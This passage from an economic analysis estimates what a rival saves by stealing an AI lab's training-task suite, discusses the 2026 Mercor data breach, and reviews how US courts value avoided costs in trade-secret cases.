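Adapting the suite is mostly engineering. A task written for one lab's training system depends on particular tools, time limits and ways of reporting a score. If a second model judges the work, it may be an internal one that the thief doesn't have. Using a different judge will change some scores, so someone has to check the graders again. A thief can't ask the vendor for help when a replica breaks. The calculation assumes that adaptation takes 30 people six months, compared with 50 people for nine months to rebuild, and that three-quarters of the replicas are useful.

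| Part of the suite | Cost to rebuild | What the thief can use | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written tasks, with checks | $127.6m | 60,000 of 100,000, at $1,180 each | $70.8m |
| Software-made tasks | $32.6m | 100,000 of 200,000, at $99 each | $9.9m |
| Replicas | $21m | Three-quarters | $15.8m |
| Staff | $37.5m | 30 people for 6 months, not 50 for 9 | $22.5m |
| Testing expert tasks it then rejects | – | 25,000 at $96 each | −$2.4m |
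| **Total** | **$219m** | | **$117m** |

The thief saves a little over half the bill. The shares in the third column are guesses, and the one that affects the saving most is the share of expert-written tasks that suit the thief's model. If 50,000 expert-written tasks were unsuitable instead of 25,000, the saving would fall to $85 million, and if only 5,000 were, it would rise to $142 million.

The rebuild cost is uncertain by about a factor of three in either direction. If the thief saved the same share whatever the true cost, the saving would be between $37 million and $350 million.

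### How fast a stolen suite goes stale

The deduction for unsuitable tasks depends on how the two models compare. If the thief's model is as good as the owner's, roughly the same tasks will be too easy for both. A weaker model might pass only 20% of the time on a task that the owner retired when its own model reached 70%, so the retired tasks could suit the weaker model well. The rebuild bill doesn't count retired tasks, so a thief with a weaker model might get some useful material on top of the $117 million.

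Tasks that are too hard are less of a loss than tasks that are too easy. Barber and Denain report that one person in the industry wanted a mix of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. After some training, the model starts to solve tasks that it used to fail every time, so a thief could keep the tasks with a 0% pass rate for later, provided they are solvable.

An older copy would also save the thief less. Jerry Wu claims that complexity has to double every six to eight months. Suppose this loosely means that half of a suite's tasks become too easy every seven months. If the copy was a year old when the thief got it, only about 30% of its tasks would still be hard enough for a frontier model. Replicas should last longer, because a lab can write harder tasks for the same imitation spreadsheet.

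### Time, failures and the owner's priorities

The central estimate allows nine months for a rebuild, and the thief needs about six to sort and adapt what it took, so it gains about three months. To put a price on that gain, suppose the following:

- The rival spends a quarter as much on research computing as OpenAI's projected $19 billion for 2026. That is about $1.2 billion over three months.
- A fifth of it, or about $240 million, goes to reinforcement learning.
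- Without the stolen suite, half of that training would achieve little for lack of good tasks.

On these assumptions, three months are worth about $120 million, roughly as much as the tasks. The weakest assumption is the half, because Barber and Denain say that adding compute without varied, high-quality tasks risks wasting much of it but give no proportion. A sensible rival would also move some computers to other research while it waited. If that recovered three-quarters of the loss, the three months would be worth only $30 million.

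Sales offer a rough check. A rival earning $1 billion a month, and keeping half of each extra dollar after running costs, would need 8% more revenue for three months to gain $120 million. That could happen if a better model came out ahead of a competitor's, but it is far from certain. (Adding the extra sales to the compute saving would be double counting, since better training is what produces the better model.)

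The thief also avoids paying for some failed tasks. If a buyer would have had to discard a fifth of its deliveries, it would have paid 25% more for each usable task. For 60,000 usable tasks at $1,000 each, that adds $15 million to the saving. But the finished suite contains only the tasks that were kept, so it doesn't show which vendors delivered bad work or which kinds of task failed to improve the model. Without the owner's internal records, a thief could easily repeat those mistakes when commissioning new tasks.

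A thief could see how much of the suite is about spreadsheets, law or cybersecurity, and so which skills the owner thought worth paying for. The thief could also copy those proportions. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a good collection needs a smooth range of difficulty, and another said that tasks should build on common skills instead of being unrelated. Working out such a mixture takes experiments, which the thief would not have to run.

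It is hard to put a price on what a thief would learn from the suite. A rival can learn some of it legally from job advertisements, vendors' catalogues and the owner's released models. The suite may also reflect old plans, since a lab that bought thousands of tasks for some skill last year may have since decided they didn't help.

### The thief still pays for compute

A thief who stole the tasks would still need computers to train on. Erdil and colleagues forecast $2,400 of compute per task, so a task bought for $200 to $2,000 would be only 8% to 45% of the combined cost. The $2,400 is disputed, so the table also shows the shares for lower compute figures.

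| Compute per task | Where the figure comes from | Task's share at $200 | Task's share at $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | Erdil and colleagues' forecast for 2026 | 8% | 45% |
| $800 | The same forecast without a threefold markup on compute | 20% | 71% |
| $480 | Rollout lengths of August 2025 | 29% | 81% |
| $280 | Foody's example of training GLM 4.7 | 42% | 88% |

The less compute each task uses, the larger the share of total spending a thief saves. At $2,400 per task, compute for the 300,000 tasks in the central estimate would cost $720 million. The suite and the training together would cost $939 million, and the thief would save 12% of that. At $480 per task, compute would cost $144 million and the thief would save 32% of the total.

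Even a free task wastes compute if it is poor, and the waste is larger when compute costs are high. Suppose the model learns half as much from a stolen task as from one made for it. If training on the task takes $2,400 of compute, $1,200 is wasted, slightly more than the $1,180 saved by stealing it. If it takes $480, only $240 is wasted, so stealing it is still worthwhile. A rival with long, expensive rollouts should therefore use only the stolen tasks that fit its model well, which would reduce the saving below $117 million.

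### The Mercor breach

The closest real case is the theft of data from Mercor in March 2026. The attack began with LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the hacking group TeamPCP published two malicious versions of the library on 27 March. They were available for about 40 minutes and collected passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

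Another group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data. According to court filings and the hackers, it consisted of roughly three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents, 939 gigabytes of source code and a 211-gigabyte user database. Almost three-quarters of the data was therefore video and identity files, which are no use for training a model to do office work.

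Lapsus$ published samples as evidence of the breach at Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI. The samples seemed to include workplace chat messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems (Nolan, 2026). Nolan also mentions unconfirmed reports that customers' datasets and information about their secret projects had leaked. The Next Web suggests that the breach may have exposed how labs select data and instruct the people who label it. WIRED reported that it was unclear whether the material would help a competitor.

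The size of the files is a poor guide to their value. A prompt and a detailed set of marking criteria might take up 50 kilobytes, so 100,000 of them would take up five gigabytes, about a tenth of a percent of what Lapsus$ claimed to have. Mercor's source code could also contain graders, or software for managing tasks. So the stolen data could have included a valuable set of tasks even if no description of it mentions them.

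Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely and, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, later ended the relationship. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going, and Anthropic had said nothing publicly about its exposure by early April. Meta's decision suggests that it took the risk to its own secrets seriously, but a company may also drop a supplier for poor security, whatever the thieves got.

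In a later notice about the incident, summarised by teiss, Mercor said that the effect on customer data was limited because many customers work on their own platforms instead of Mercor's. If that is right, many of the tasks its experts wrote were never on the systems that the hackers reached. Mercor investigated with outside firms, including Google's Mandiant, but it has an incentive to play down the damage, and its explanation doesn't cover all customers. Kannegieter, writing soon after the breach, didn't know how much annotated data or information about labs' methods had leaked, and Mercor's notice doesn't give an amount either.

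Most public argument since then has been about personal data. By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions over material such as interview recordings, facial data and screenshots of contractors' computers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Those cases concern harm to the contractors and may never establish what a competitor could have learned.

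Garry Tan, the president of the startup investor Y Combinator, gave the highest valuation. The blog post *Mercor breach* (2026) quotes him as saying that the leak gave China "Billions and billions of value". That seems too high for the tasks alone, because Mercor's total revenue for 2025 and the first half of 2026 was less than $1.25 billion. He may also have been counting the labs' methods, but he didn't know what was in the files.

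The thieves' reported price of $1 million probably understates the data's value, because the seller was offering it to several buyers at once, none of them could easily check the contents, and a company caught using it would face lawsuits. In the calculation above, a thief saves $1,180 on each usable expert-written task, so a buyer would recover the $1 million with about 850 such tasks.

### How US courts value the saving

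American courts make a similar calculation in trade secret cases. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it isn't generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner can claim its losses plus any "unjust enrichment" of the thief not already counted in those losses, or it can claim a reasonable royalty instead. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can also award up to twice that amount as punishment. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether development costs that the thief avoided count as unjust enrichment when the owner has lost little.

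The case most favourable to owners is Epic v. Tata. Epic makes software for health records. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company with a competing product, downloaded thousands of Epic's confidential documents without permission and used some of them to make a spreadsheet comparing the two products. Justia's *Epic Systems Corp. v. Tata Consultancy Services Ltd* (2020) recounts that Tata used the spreadsheet to try to enter the American market, win over an Epic customer and fix gaps in its own software. A jury awarded Epic $140 million for the benefit Tata got from the spreadsheet, and the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the award. The court rejected a further $100 million for other uses of Epic's information because Epic hadn't proved them.

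The $140 million was what Tata saved, not what Epic spent. The jury started from about $200 million and reduced it because Tata would have done the work in India, according to IPWatchdog's *Trade Secrets Lessons from Epic Systems v. Tata Consultancy Services* (2020). Tata's expert had argued for a cut of 30% to 40% to reflect lower wages, as MoloLamken's *The Debate Over Avoided Cost Damages in Trade Secret Misappropriation Cases* (2026) explains. By the same reasoning, a court would price the tasks in a stolen training suite at what the thief would have paid its own experts. If a Chinese lab could have hired local graduates at $15 an hour to make a task, a court might value that task far below what an American lab paid for it. If the task needed American lawyers, the price would be much the same for both labs.

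Syntel v. TriZetto went the other way. TriZetto makes Facets, a program that health insurers use to process claims, and also earns money by installing and customising it for them. Syntel was a subcontractor for that work. After their contract ended, Syntel kept using TriZetto's trade secrets to compete for the same customers. A jury awarded TriZetto about $285 million for the development costs Syntel had avoided.

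The Second Circuit, the appeals court in New York, cancelled that award in *Syntel Sterling Best Shores Mauritius, Ltd. v. the TriZetto Grp* (2023). Syntel had made $823,899 in profit from using the secrets on one customer's upgrade. TriZetto's expert put its lost profits at $8.5 million, and the judges saw no harm beyond that. The trial judge had already banned Syntel from using the secrets again, so it could no longer profit from whatever it had saved. The secrets were still secret, and Facets was worth more than before. The judges thought $285 million would be a windfall for TriZetto and in effect a punishment for Syntel. They openly disagreed with the reasoning in Epic v. Tata, where Epic had suffered no economic harm and the court had also banned further use.

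The $285 million was also a weak measure of Syntel's saving. TriZetto had spent more than $500 million developing Facets, and its expert counted only the spending between 2004 and 2014, leaving out work that clients had paid for. That made the figure a historical cost, but the jury was supposed to decide what Syntel would have paid to get the same result honestly. Syntel never offered its own estimate. A consulting company would hardly have written a whole insurance program to win consulting work, especially when other consultants often got access to TriZetto's materials free.

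The Second Circuit said avoided costs might still be appropriate if a thief used the secret to develop a competing product, destroyed the secret's value, or couldn't be stopped from profiting further. According to Farella's *Recovering Avoided Costs as Damages (Part 2)?*, TriZetto did win $70 million for lost profits, about a quarter of the original award, at a second trial on damages.

Another case against Tata left the disagreement unresolved. In November 2025 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, upheld $56 million in avoided costs and $112 million in punitive damages for secrets that Tata took from Computer Sciences Corporation, but it narrowed the ban on Tata's future use of them. 600 Camp's *Injunction, Modified* (2025) explains that a company that has paid the development costs is in the same position as one that did the work lawfully, so the court can't also take away what it built.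 Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Allows Circuit Split to Persist, Leaving Intact Avoided-Cost Damages Theory* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear Tata's appeal in June 2026. The outcome can therefore still depend on where the owner sues.

A court following the Fifth Circuit could award the full $117 million saving calculated above and add up to $234 million as punishment, for a total of up to $351 million. In the Second Circuit, the owner would first have to show harm beyond its lost profits. The owner would have a better argument than TriZetto did, since a rival that trains its own model on a stolen suite is using the secret to develop a competing product. The argument would be stronger still if the thief had published the tasks, because published tasks are no longer trade secrets.

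A ban on further use would also work less well than it did against Syntel, because the rival could delete the stolen files but its model's weights would keep what it had learned from them. *Syntel v. TriZetto* (Yoo, 2026) describes a similar problem in General Electric v. Sung, a Massachusetts case in which the judge didn't trust the defendant to "unlearn" a secret manufacturing method and banned it from making a whole class of products for seven years. A judge could treat a model trained on stolen tasks the same way. But if the ban covered the model itself, the rival would lose most of what it had gained, and the claim for avoided costs would be weaker under the Second Circuit's reasoning.

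To bring such a case, the owner would have to specify what the thief took. TriZetto gave the jury a list of 104 secrets and put the documents or source code for each into evidence. A lab would have to do something similar for its tasks and graders, giving a court the kind of inventory that no lab has been willing to publish.
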